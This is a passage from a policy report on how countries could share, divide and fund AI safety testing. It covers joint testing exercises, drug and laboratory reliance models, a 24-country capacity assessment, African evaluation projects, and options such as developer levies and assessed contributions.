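| Staff exchange | Pay, confidentiality and security clearance | Foreign staff joining the most secret work | Practical skills that are hard to write down |
| Division of labour | Who tests for which danger, and how they report it | Showing partners exactly how a secret test works | Depth in one field instead of thin coverage of many |
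| Accepting each other's results | Test quality, model versions and the form of reports | Passing on findings that a company has restricted | An answer without running the test |
| One pooled facility | Location, voting, security and admission | Bringing in secret intelligence or unreleased models without their owners' consent | Computing it could not afford alone |

Countries have made the most progress in sharing testing software. Singapore ran the fraud and leak tests on Moonshot, its own free platform, and the hacking tests used UK AISI's Inspect. The US did not take part in the agent exercise, but the testers used the US centre's published version of the harder hacking benchmark.

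Sharing test tools also spreads their mistakes. The instructions for one hacking task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of the weaker model's failed attempts and 13% of the stronger model's. If ten institutes use the same faulty task, their agreement is little evidence that the results are correct. For the most important dangers, at least two institutes should therefore build their tests separately.

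Staff can learn when to distrust a score by working with a more experienced team, but not from software. Such exchanges are a burden for a small institute. If an institute with 12 staff sends two of them abroad for six months, it loses about 8% of its working time that year, and the host may offer them permanent jobs. Some of the expertise may be available in the institute's own country. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists five outside research groups that contributed to the agent exercise, including a university institute and a security company.

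Dividing the work would save much more. If each of the Network's ten members tested the same ten models for the same four dangers, together they would spend $36 million a year, at the $90,000 per test assumed earlier. If only two members ran each test, so that one could check the other, the total would fall to $7.2 million. Each member would still need staff who could understand the results.

Relying on a single specialist would be risky. A country that had left all its cyber testing to the UK would have had no alternative when UK AISI paused its riskiest tests in 2026. A second specialist could take over if one institute had a security failure, but two institutes that depend on the same American companies for access could still lose it at the same time.

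### What drug regulators and laboratories can teach

Drug regulators have long accepted each other's work. Under an approach called reliance, a regulator gives weight to a trusted foreign regulator's assessment but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. It checks that the product is the one the other regulator assessed and considers whether local conditions could change the conclusion. For some medicines, regulators also require a bridging study, a small extra trial to test whether foreign results hold for the local population.

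This approach fits AI testing well. Kenya could accept a British finding about a model's hacking skills, for example, and then run a short test in Kiswahili to check whether the safeguards still held. Both countries would need to test the same model version with the same filters, and Kenya would need the details of the British test, not just a pass result.

Countries need time to build enough trust to rely on each other's work. In 2017 the US and the EU agreed to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, a much narrower task than judging whether a medicine is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration took until July 2019 to assess all 28 national inspectorates in the EU. It also had to agree to share confidential inspection findings, including trade secrets.

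AI institutes may find it harder than drug regulators do to share secrets with their counterparts abroad. A company must submit its evidence to a drug regulator before it can sell a medicine, whereas UK AISI gets access to models with the developer's consent and may have to keep what it learns confidential. An access agreement could help by naming, before testing begins, the governments entitled to the full findings.

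Laboratories have a more formal system, in which a national accreditation body checks whether a laboratory is competent to perform particular tests, usually against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation bodies also examine each other and, under an arrangement in operation since 2001, recognise each other's accreditation. This gives a government grounds to accept a foreign laboratory's measurement of, say, lead in drinking water.

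The system also relies on proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their separate measurements. A laboratory whose result is far from the others has to find out why. The Network's exercises have lacked this so far.

A proficiency test for AI would be fairly cheap. Every institute could get the same open-weight model and 300 tasks, run each task once and submit its score before seeing anyone else's. At the $100 per run assumed earlier, the runs would cost $30,000 per institute, or $300,000 for all ten. If the runs were independent and the success rate was near 50%, chance would usually separate two institutes' scores by no more than 8 percentage points. A larger gap would suggest their methods differed. The institutes should then repeat the test with their own prompts and tools, because elicitation is probably where competent teams differ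 most.

A joint AI test has no known correct answer, unlike a water test in which the organiser adds a measured amount of lead. All ten institutes could therefore agree and still underestimate what the model can do. AI tests also go out of date much faster than chemical ones, so it would make more sense to accredit an institute's procedures for testing a field such as hacking than its use of one benchmark.

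### A pooled facility

The members could instead pay for one large testing centre. A leading body was estimated to cost $98 million, which would be $9.8 million per member if split equally, less than half the cost of a medium-sized national institute. The smallest members would gain the most computing power, but each would still need some staff at home to decide what to ask and how to use the answers.

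Access would be the main obstacle. American companies would have to send unreleased models to a centre that foreign governments partly controlled, and the US government could forbid it. The host country could also restrict the centre's work. Members might not share their secret biology and cyber tests, which include some of those the centre would need most.

A centre for open-weight models would avoid much of this, because members could test a published model without the developer's permission. It could run the largest open models, which are expensive for a small institute to host, and let each member examine them in its own languages. Members could also invite outside scientists, including Chinese ones, to work on less sensitive tests. The centre would not help members get access to closed models before release.

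## Where are the gaps in capacity most serious?

A shared centre for open-weight models would give small countries computing power. Many of them also lack people who can attack a model to test it, an office that collects incident reports, or the legal power to stop a deployment. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference published an assessment of 24 countries on these and other measures.

### What 24 countries have in place

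The assessors chose 22 indicators, such as safety research and incident reporting, and broke them down into 130 yes-or-no questions. They looked for public evidence up to 31 August 2026, mainly laws, official announcements and standards catalogues. Investigations, exercises and other actions counted only if they took place after the start of 2024. If the assessors found no evidence, they answered no.

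Based on the answers, each country got a grade on each indicator: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. Fixed rules determine the grades, rather than a points total. On incident reporting, for example, a country gets at least an A if it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and a published record of officials handling one. A country with only the channel gets a B. The assessors describe countries with an S or an A as having "relatively stable arrangements".

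The number of countries in the third column is calculated from the published shares.

| Capacity | Share graded S or A | Countries out of 24 | What an A requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | About two-thirds | About 16 | National AI standards, a seat on the international standards committee and one supporting arrangement |
| Independent verification of AI systems | More than 40% | At least 10 | A required assessment or official scheme, plus continued supervision or published findings |
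| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% | At most 9 | Published red-team results and tests of whole systems, or tests of whole systems plus official rules and guidance |
| Cross-border information sharing and exercises | Fewer than 30% | At most 7 | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, plus a sharing agreement or joint notice |
| Incident reporting | About a quarter | About 6 | A channel, a legal duty and a record of handling an incident |
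| Controls on deployment | About a fifth | About 5 | Rules on deployment or risk reduction, a way to suspend or withdraw a system, and a case since 2024 in which officials restricted one |

Countries did much better at writing standards than at stopping systems or handling incidents. Part of that difference comes from how the indicators are graded. A country can get an A for standards largely by adopting international ones and joining a committee. An A for deployment controls requires that its officials have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system in the past three years, so a country with good rules and no reason to use them gets a B at best.

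The grades are also a poor measure of how good the testing is. For adversarial testing, the assessors looked at companies' own model reports as well as those of public institutes, so a country with a large developer might get an A without having a public testing body. None of the 130 questions covers how many testers a country has, how much computing power they can use, or whether developers show them unreleased models. But the assessment may also miss some capacity, because secret government tests leave no public evidence.

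The grades come from an assessment by the World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation founded in 2022 and headquartered in Beijing. Contributors to the assessment include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, which all develop AI models, and one of the three co-leads is a Cambridge researcher. The grading rules are public, so a sceptic could check a country's grades. The assessors did not add up the grades to rank the countries, which would have been the most contentious step.

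### Differences between rich and poor countries

Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, and they did best overall, especially in safety research, evaluation and specialist bodies. The eight upper-middle-income countries, which include Brazil, China and South Africa, have made progress on institutions and risk monitoring but are weaker on assigning responsibility and on international cooperation. The remaining three countries did about as well overall as the upper-middle-income group but were weaker on safety testing.

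That third group consists of Egypt, Ethiopia and India, so each country makes up a third of the result. India has a national AI programme worth about $1.25 billion, which makes it a poor guide to what Ethiopia can do, let alone Malawi or Nepal. The assessors chose countries partly because they had public information about them, so countries with little to publish were less likely to be included. The world as a whole is probably worse prepared than these 24. The assessors warn against extending their findings to other countries.

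National grades can also hide what happens inside a country. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026), a study of cybersecurity capacity in poorer countries, points out that a government can gain a voice in global talks without its new capacity reaching households.

### Designing a test and controlling what it runs on

Countries can take part in testing without being able to do it themselves. Adan and colleagues distinguish control over an evaluation's design from control over its infrastructure. Design includes deciding what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score them. Infrastructure includes computing, data, money and access to the model, and whoever provides these can set conditions on them. They applied this distinction to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, using public documents. Three researchers coded each project separately and then settled their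 disagreements.

| What the African participants controlled | Projects | Their independence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the design nor the infrastructure, or only part of the design | 4 | None in one, minimal in one, not assessed in two |
| The design, but not the infrastructure | 5 | Partial in three; the other two ran no models |
| The design and at least part of the infrastructure | 3 | High in two, partial in one |

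For example, Masakhane, an African research community, controlled only the design of Uhura, a set of science and truthfulness questions in six African languages. It had people translate the questions, but the team tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services, using free credits from OpenAI, and several co-authors worked for OpenAI.

The two projects with high independence paid for their computing in other ways. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to study speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, and needed only about 20 hours on high-end chips. South African universities used their own computers and paid cloud services to analyse the sentiment of over 115,000 tweets, and volunteers labelled the data. Both projects were cheap, but neither tested a closed frontier model, so they don't show that an African team could test one independently.

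Hardware was not always the obstacle. In another project, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans, and researchers in Barcelona analysed them on a single ordinary graphics card. The hospitals had no role in designing the study, so more chips would have made little difference to them.

Teams that controlled only the test design never had more than partial independence. That result partly reflects how Adan and colleagues define independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests, and it rests on only three projects that ran models. They treat a foundation grant as fully under the team's control while it lasts and company credits as only partly so, which helps explain why Sunbird scored higher than Lelapa AI, a South African company that used free Microsoft credits. Even with these limits, the ability to repeat tests matters in practice, because a team without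 it can't check whether the next model is any safer.

### Kenya and Canada in the joint exercises

If poverty were the whole explanation, the Network's rich members would control both the design and the infrastructure of its joint exercises. Adan and colleagues checked this by recording each member's role in all three exercises, as described in the reports.

| Members | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
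|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the UK | In all three exercises | In all three |
| Australia | In both exercises where it had a recorded role | In both |
| France | In one of its two | In both |
| Japan, Korea and the US | In one of their two | In one |
| EU AI Office | In one of its two | In neither |
| Kenya | In neither of its two | In one |
| Canada | In neither of its two | In neither |

Kenya's role grew over time. It graded and analysed Kiswahili answers in the multilingual exercise, and in the agent exercise it also wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. France was the only other member outside the leading pair to write new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own methods, and the reports don't mention any right for Kenya to rerun them.

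The reports don't show Canada or Kenya running a model. Both translated, graded and analysed test material. Canada is rich, so low income can't fully explain the pattern. Either country may have preferred this role, but the reports don't give reasons, and they may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

The difference matters more for Kenya because it has fewer ways to test models outside the Network. Canada has C$50 million over five years for its institute and could rent servers right away. Adan and colleagues want each participant in future exercises to get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. That would slow the exercises and probably introduce more errors at first, but members would learn to do a full evaluation.

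### Why project grants leave little lasting capacity

All twelve African projects ran on temporary resources. IrokoBench, a benchmark in 17 African languages, relied on grants and credits from five sources. Adan and colleagues also reviewed the access programmes that companies and foundations offer researchers. None provides long-term access that renews automatically, and the companies don't disclose their rules on what researchers may publish.

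Suppose a team gets computing credits for 12 months and then waits four months for its next award. If leading developers release a model every two months, the team misses two of every eight models. It may also lose its engineer during the wait, because a grant that pays for a study rarely pays someone to stay afterwards. The next project would then have to hire and train a replacement before it could run the old test.

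Grants do produce lasting resources. IrokoBench's translations are still useful, and AfroBench, which covers 64 languages, has a smaller version that others can run cheaply. But somebody has to run these benchmarks on new models, replace tasks that have become too easy and investigate odd results. Adan and colleagues found no African project with all three of its own computing, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate, but the public record does not show that it has dedicated computing.

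Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, argue that the underlying problem is instead a lack of funded demand, and that auditors would appear if someone required audits and paid for them. They found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia over the past decade, although researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

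Both work in AI auditing, so they stand to gain from more demand for it. Their argument is still persuasive for systems a government has already bought, because the government can make an audit a condition of the contract. It is weaker for frontier models. In September 2026, Britain had both money and demand, but UK AISI still lost access to new American models for weeks.

### Ranking six gaps

The next table scores six gaps from 1 to 3 on three criteria. For harm, a 3 means that the gap could allow a disaster that kills many people. For how few can fill the gap, 1 means almost any government can, 2 means dozens of organisations can and 3 means only a handful can. For time to build, 1 means less than a year, 2 means one to three years and 3 means longer. The scores are judgements, since nobody has measured most of these directly. The table ranks the gaps by total score, breaking ties first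 by harm score and then by whether the gap holds up other work.

| Gap | Harm if unfilled | How few can fill it | Time to build | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent access to unreleased models | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Biology testing | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Verification between states | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Agent testing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Testing in more languages | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Incident reporting | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

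The most serious gap is in independent access, because without it outsiders can't test a closed model for any danger before release. The UN's scientific panel found that developers conduct many safety assessments themselves, according to UN News (2026). Few others can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists the British and American centres, along with private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and notes that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill.

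Few governments have much influence over the developers, either. *UN's first global AI science panel* (The Next Web, 2026) reports the panel's finding that two countries hold about 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems. A company can grant access within days, but a legal right to it takes longer to establish. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and gained the power to demand access two years later.

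Biology testing gets the same score. A mistake could help someone start an epidemic, and only SecureBio, of the four private evaluators just named, specialises in biology. Hiring many less experienced people would not solve the shortage. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that writing a good, hard test item takes deep knowledge of a field, familiarity with how AI models fail and skill in designing tests, and that few people have all three. It argues that ten thousand weaker test writers can't replace a hundred excellent ones, because they mostly produce questions that frontier models find easy. The figures are illustrative, but the argument is plausible for biology. Companies can also use the shortage to avoid the EU code's requirement for outside evaluators.

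Verification between states would take the longest to build, because several methods are still at the research stage. The World Internet Conference's figure of more than 40% for independent verification doesn't apply here because it covers checks on AI systems and organisations, not on another government's promises. The harm score is 2 because the US and China have no agreement on AI training that either could break. If they sign one, the score should rise to 3 and verification between states would move to the top of the table.

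Agent testing is less scarce. Several Network members have already tested agents, though their common guidance barely covers them. About a third of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for agents' permissions and tracing responsibility. Agents have already broken into outside systems, so a reader who expects much worse attacks soon could reasonably raise the harm score to 3.

Testing in different languages is difficult because it requires native speakers, engineers and computing power in the same place. Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the computing power it needs. In the agent exercise, the speakers best able to spot scoring errors in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili had little control over the scoring. A partnership could fix this fairly quickly, since the Network's multilingual and agent exercises took place only five months apart.

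Incident reporting ranks last among these gaps because almost any government could start it within months, though a legal duty to report would take longer. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common format for AI incident reports in February 2025, so a new office wouldn't have to design its own. Without reports, countries can't learn from each other's accidents, but those accidents may be small.

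### Where other priorities change the order

A reader who cares most about harm that is already happening might change the harm scores to 3 for agents, languages and incident reporting, 2 for access, and 1 for biology and verification. If this reader also counted harm twice, agent testing would come first with 10 points, followed by languages and access with 9 each, incident reporting and verification with 8 each, and biology with 7.

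The World Internet Conference considers crime, false information and failures of critical systems the most pressing concerns, and says the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood. It emphasises gaps in incident reporting, emergency response and cross-border exchange. It points to Polaris II as a possible model for joint exercises. In Polaris II, held in April 2026, the World Health Organization had several countries rehearse their response to a disease outbreak.

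A funder with money for only one year would rank the gaps in almost the reverse of the table's order. Incident reporting and languages would come first because a year is enough to make real progress on both, while a year's work on verification might produce only a prototype.

Kenya has a further reason to put languages first. It could rely on a British biology test, since instructions for growing a dangerous virus are dangerous everywhere. But few foreign institutes will write tests about mobile-money fraud in Kiswahili unless Kenya asks them to, so it would otherwise have to write its own.

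Other critics would object that the table leaves out the systems that affect most people. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a check should apply to a particular use of a model, because the same model might screen job applicants in one office and draft emails in another. They also say that developers rarely give the organisations using these systems the information needed to evaluate them.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe their organisation's audit of a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for welfare risks. The auditors concluded that in practice the system mostly detected poverty. The government received the audit in March 2020, and nobody has released the full report. A body that tests frontier models would probably never have looked at the system.

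If testing of deployed systems were added to the table, it might score 3 for present harm but only 1 or 2 for scarcity, because hundreds of firms already sell AI assurance in Britain alone. Access would still be a problem. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records, but it could not get access and published its methods and human rights findings instead.

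## Who should pay for testing and verification?

Filling these gaps would be cheap compared with building the models. By the earlier estimate, a leading testing body would cost about $98 million a year, while four American companies plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026. It is harder to find funders who will keep paying for years and can't use the money to influence the results.

### Why companies and single states underpay

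A good test benefits many people who did not pay for it. If Singapore builds a reliable test of whether AI agents commit fraud, other regulators can use the results, developers learn what to fix, and banks everywhere may lose less money. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. A secret test only partly fits this definition, because its owner can refuse to share it. But if the test keeps a dangerous model off the market, people in every country are safer.

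*The Benchmark Ceiling* includes a simple model in which whoever builds a test captures only part of its value. Suppose the total benefit of a test, in millions of dollars, is ten times the square root of the amount spent on it. The world would do best to spend $25 million, for a benefit of $50 million. A company that captures a fifth of the benefit would spend only $1 million, because each dollar beyond that earns it less than a dollar.

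States acting alone can do even worse. If ten states each get a tenth of the benefit and consider only their own interests, they will spend $250,000 in total, because no state gains by adding more once the total reaches that amount. They would all be better off if each paid $2.5 million, but each would prefer that the other nine paid.

Real governments are more willing to pay than this suggests. Britain pays for a large institute because the institute also gives it skilled staff, influence and early warning of threats to its own networks. But as Britain does more, its allies have less reason to pay for the same work.

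Tests also wear out, so funders have to keep paying for new ones. Suppose a group of countries wants to keep 20 difficult cyber ranges in use, at the earlier estimate of $750,000 each. If a range lasts 14 months, about as long as the hardest level of FrontierMath did, they have to replace 17 a year for almost $13 million. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that replacements also get more expensive as models improve, because the shortage of good test writers gets worse.

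The paper supports this with pay data for over 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that hires experts to train and evaluate AI. They typically earned more per hour there than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This suggests the skill is scarce, though it doesn't show what a safety test costs.

Companies have a reason to pay for some tests, but they may do so to influence what the tests cover. According to the paper, developers gain more from influencing the choice of tasks as scores begin to affect regulation and reputation. They could do this without falsifying any results, for instance by funding only tests of dangers that their own models handle well.

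### Six sources of money

| Source | Who decides | How steady it is | Whom the testers depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| National budget | The legislature, usually every year | Fairly steady, but priorities change | The government of the day |
| Levy or fee on developers | The legislature sets the rules and a regulator collects | Steady if it follows costs, less so if it follows the industry's fortunes | The industry as a whole, and whoever renews the law |
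| Assessed contributions | Member states agree on a budget and a scale | Steady on paper, but large members may pay late | The largest payers |
| Voluntary fund | Each donor | Poor, unless donors commit for several years | Donors with their own priorities |
| Philanthropy | A foundation or a rich individual | Good for the length of a grant | A few donors |
| Free credits or access | The company | Poor, since the company can stop | The company whose models they test |

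National budgets now fund most government testing, and they suit work that uses secret intelligence. Their main weakness is that each government funds tests that address its own concerns, so Kenya can't count on British taxpayers to pay for tests in Kiswahili.

A fixed budget also buys less as prices rise. If prices rose by 3.8% a year, the $20 million that the House bill would authorise for the US centre in 2032 would buy only what $16.6 million bought in 2027.

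### Drug companies and online platforms already pay

American drug companies have helped pay for reviews of their own products since 1992. According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, an application that needs clinical data costs $4,600,753 in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Companies also pay $416,857 a year for each eligible approved product, up to five per application. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation, puts the programme's base revenue for the year at about $1.52 billion, up almost 6%, before inflation and other adjustments.

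The application fee is due on submission, so the FDA gets paid whether or not it approves the drug. It can waive fees to protect public health, or when they would be a serious barrier to innovation. A small business can also ask for a waiver on its first application. AI testing would need similar exceptions, because a fee that OpenAI would barely notice could stop a university from releasing a model.

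The fees still depend on politics. Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and the current law runs until September 2027. The annual product fees also fall due only after Congress passes a spending law that lets the FDA collect and use them. The FDA's *FY 2023 - FY 2027 PDUFA Five-Year Financial Plan* refers to a letter of performance goals that accompanied the last renewal. Companies that pay for reviews want quick answers, and the FDA credits the fees with speeding up reviews. In AI testing, a similar exchange of fees for speed could leave testers too little time for elicitation.

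The EU charges a different kind of fee to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. The European Commission estimates what supervising them will cost the following year and divides that amount among them, mainly by number of users. It charged them €58.2 million in 2024 for its work in 2025, according to Euronews (2025). No platform's fee may exceed 0.05% of its provider's worldwide profit in the previous year.

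The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) shows that the Commission spent only €42.6 million of the money in 2025, partly because it hired staff later than planned. This covered the equivalent of about 138 full-time employees, along with outside experts and computer systems. The Commission will take the unspent €15.7 million into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. For 2026 it charged €54.8 million, and every company paid by the deadline.

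Several of those companies were also suing. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission had put its method for counting users in the individual fee decisions, but the law required it to adopt the method in a separate legal act (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, press release, 2025). The court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay. It kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, so that the Commission could correct the procedure.

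The dispute continued after the judgment. Both cases were under appeal in March 2026, and the Commission counted eleven proceedings over the fees. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that the newer challenges, from companies including Google and Amazon, concern how the Commission counts users and calculates profits across a corporate group. Meta expected its fee for 2024 to be €11 million, according to Brussels Signal (2025), so the companies probably care about the precedent as much as the money.

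The EU has not extended the idea to all its digital rules either. PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee* reports that the EU decided not to seek a similar fee under its competition law for large platforms.

### What an AI levy could raise

The four companies with the $740 billion plans are Amazon (about $220 billion), Alphabet (up to $205 billion), Microsoft (about $170 billion) and Meta (up to $145 billion), according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). A 0.01% levy on that spending would raise $74 million a year, of which Amazon would pay about $22 million. The $74 million would cover three-quarters of the cost of a leading testing body, or the full cost of three medium-sized ones.

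Capital spending is easy to find in company accounts, but it is a rough guide to who creates the need for testing. Amazon's figure includes warehouses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, so they would pay only indirectly, through higher rents. If the building boom ended, the levy's revenue would also fall in proportion to spending, while the number of models to test might stay the same.

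| Basis for the levy | Who pays most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Companies that build data centres | Misses developers that rent, and falls when construction slows |
| Revenue from AI services | Companies that sell the most AI | Misses open-weight models that developers give away |
| Profit | Companies that can most easily afford it | A developer that makes a loss pays nothing |
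| Number of users | Developers of popular products | Nobody can count everyone who runs a downloaded model |
| Fee per model tested | Developers that release the most models | A developer may call a new model an update to avoid the fee |

The EU's experience suggests that user numbers would be particularly hard to establish. According to the General Court of the European Union's judgment in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the Commission relied on estimates from two data companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. AI users would be harder to estimate, because many people use a model inside another company's product without knowing whose model it is.

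A fee per model would match the testers' workload more closely. If developers paid as much for each model as drug companies pay for a new drug application, 20 models a year would raise $92 million, close to the budget of the leading body. The law would have to define a new model by its abilities or the computing used to train it, rather than by its version number, which the developer chooses.

Whatever the basis, the safest design starts from the approved cost of testing and divides it among developers, as the EU does with platforms. The total then doesn't depend on how well the industry does in a given year. The legislature should put the formula in the law itself, which would have avoided the mistake that led the Commission to lose its first court case.

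At 0.01%, such a levy would give companies little reason to move abroad, though critics often warn that they will. A developer that spends $10 billion on data centres would save $1 million by leaving, far less than it would cost to move a laboratory. Moving also wouldn't avoid a levy on sales in a country, which would apply wherever the seller was based. The risk is greater for a small country, because a company could stop selling there. Kenya would therefore do better to collect a levy jointly with its neighbours than alone. A foreign government might also treat a levy on its companies as a trade barrier and retaliate, which could cost far more than the levy raised.

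Capture is a more serious objection. In the arrangements described earlier, the tested company chooses and pays its own auditor, and a levy removes that choice. But companies could still lobby for a smaller budget or a weaker mandate each time the law came up for renewal. The EU example shows that a regulator can punish an industry that funds it. In December 2025, while platform fees were paying for its supervision, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, more than twice what it charged all the platforms in fees that year. A single fine doesn't rule out milder treatment elsewhere, though.

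### When large members stop paying

Under assessed contributions, the members of an international body divide its budget by a scale based largely on national income. On the UN scale, a state assessed at 0.01% would pay $10,000 a year towards an AI testing body with a $100 million annual budget, which almost any government could afford. The largest contributions are the problem. The US and China together pay 42% of the UN's regular budget, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026), so they would owe the testing body $42 million a year.

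The IAEA expects the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities under its inspection to grow rapidly, but its members agreed only to keep its 2026 budget at the 2025 amount. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. The agency had asked for an increase to match inflation, and not getting it cut its plans by €51 million over two years.

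Members then paid late. In June 2026 the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid their contributions, according to the European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a column by two former Australian officials, mainly blames the US and China, which together owe 45% of the annual budget. Under the agency's statute, a member loses its vote only when it is more than two years in arrears, so a government can pay months late every year without losing its vote.

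Chemical weapons inspectors have even worse funding problems. In November 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, mostly because the US had not paid in full, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). Its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that it would pause operational activities in December. It may also have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria, where the new government has been helping to eliminate the previous government's chemical weapons.

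The US stopped paying even though its own State Department had identified the two affected agencies as directly advancing American security, as Stricker (2026) points out in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that Washington also halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. An AI inspectorate would face an added danger, because its two largest payers would also be the states with the most to inspect. Either could weaken inspections by paying late, without leaving the agreement.

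If the US, which pays 22% on the UN scale, left the $100 million testing body and the other members covered its share, each would pay 28% more. That would be no great burden for the smallest state in the example, which would owe $12,800 instead of $10,000. But China's share would rise from about 20% to almost 26%, and the US could then dismiss the body as Chinese-funded. If nobody covered the US share, the body would lose $22 million, the cost of 88 staff at the salaries assumed earlier.

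A reserve would cover missing contributions for a while. The IAEA wants to raise its reserve to one-twelfth of its regular budget, which *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* supports. That would be about €37 million, but members recently owed the agency €124.2 million, nearly a third of what it had charged them for 2025, according to *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*. In the AI example, a reserve of one month's spending would replace the American contribution for four and a half months, and replacing it for a year would take $22 million.

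Members could also cap each state's share at 10%. The US and China would then pay $20 million between them instead of $42 million, and the other members would have to pay about 38% more. The increase would be very small for poor states but noticeable for middle-sized payers such as Japan. These middle-sized payers already pay the IAEA in full and on time, and may object to subsidising the two largest AI powers.

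Free riding is common even when payment is compulsory. Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025) reported that only 145 of the UN's 193 members had paid their 2025 dues in full with less than five weeks of the year left. In August 2026 the US planned to pay $725 million towards its debt to the UN, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. A large late payment helps, but an organisation can't rely on it to hire permanent staff.

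An AI body could reserve some benefits for members that pay, such as training places and the use of its private tests, but it should share warnings with every country. If testers find that a widely used model helps people make a pathogen, withholding the finding from a country that is behind on its dues would put everyone at risk. This limits how severely the body could punish free riders.

Companies have paid more punctually than states. The platforms paid the EU on time, even while some of them challenged the fee in court, because the Commission can enforce a debt against a company that does business in Europe, whereas nobody can enforce one against the United States. This is a good reason to fund testing partly through levies that governments collect from companies at home, even if the money then goes to an international body.

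### Voluntary funds and the UN's $3 billion target

When regular budgets fall short, international bodies ask for voluntary contributions. VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, describes how the IAEA combines regular and voluntary funding. For 2026 the agency's plans included €159.4 million of operations that its regular budget did not cover. Donors can choose which of these to support. The Korea Times column warns that this may give donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities and make it look less neutral. In AI, American and Chinese donors might each pay to test the other country's models, while nobody pays to test safeguards in languages such as Hausa.

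The largest proposed voluntary fund for AI is the Global Fund on AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for in February 2026 with a target of $3 billion. The United Nations says it would help developing countries with skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". Guterres said the sum was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue and, according to UN Geneva (2026), argued that AI businesses would benefit too. No pledges towards the target have come to light.

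Governments had already ruled out compulsory payments. The mandate for the financing proposals, in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, asks for "innovative voluntary financing options" and stresses money from companies and philanthropists. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* summarises the options that followed:

- **Bonds** would raise money now against donors' promises to pay later. If donors broke those promises, someone would still have to repay the investors.
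- **Debt forgiveness** would let a country spend on AI capacity what it would otherwise have repaid. This helps only countries whose creditors agree.
- **Co-financing** would combine the fund's money with loans from development banks or private investment in local companies. It suits data centres better than testing, which earns little revenue.
- **Grants tied to results** would release money as countries met agreed goals. A new institute might need the money before it could meet any.

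The report also mentions donations of digital assets from cryptocurrency exchanges, which could lose much of their value before the fund spent them.

None of these options is designed specifically for testing, and ministers could easily choose to fund computing centres instead, because they can open those in public. But even a small share of the money would fund several testing bodies. With local salaries of $100,000, the small testing body described earlier would cost about $2.5 million a year instead of $4.3 million. Two per cent of the UN's target would be $60 million, enough to run four such bodies for six years. Spreading the same money over 24 countries for one year would repeat the problem with short project grants.

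### Donations and free credits

Philanthropists can move faster than governments and pay for work that no government has requested. They can also support testers, such as METR, that refuse developers' money. But a foundation may lose interest after one grant, and a field that depends on a few donors will tend to study the risks those donors worry about.

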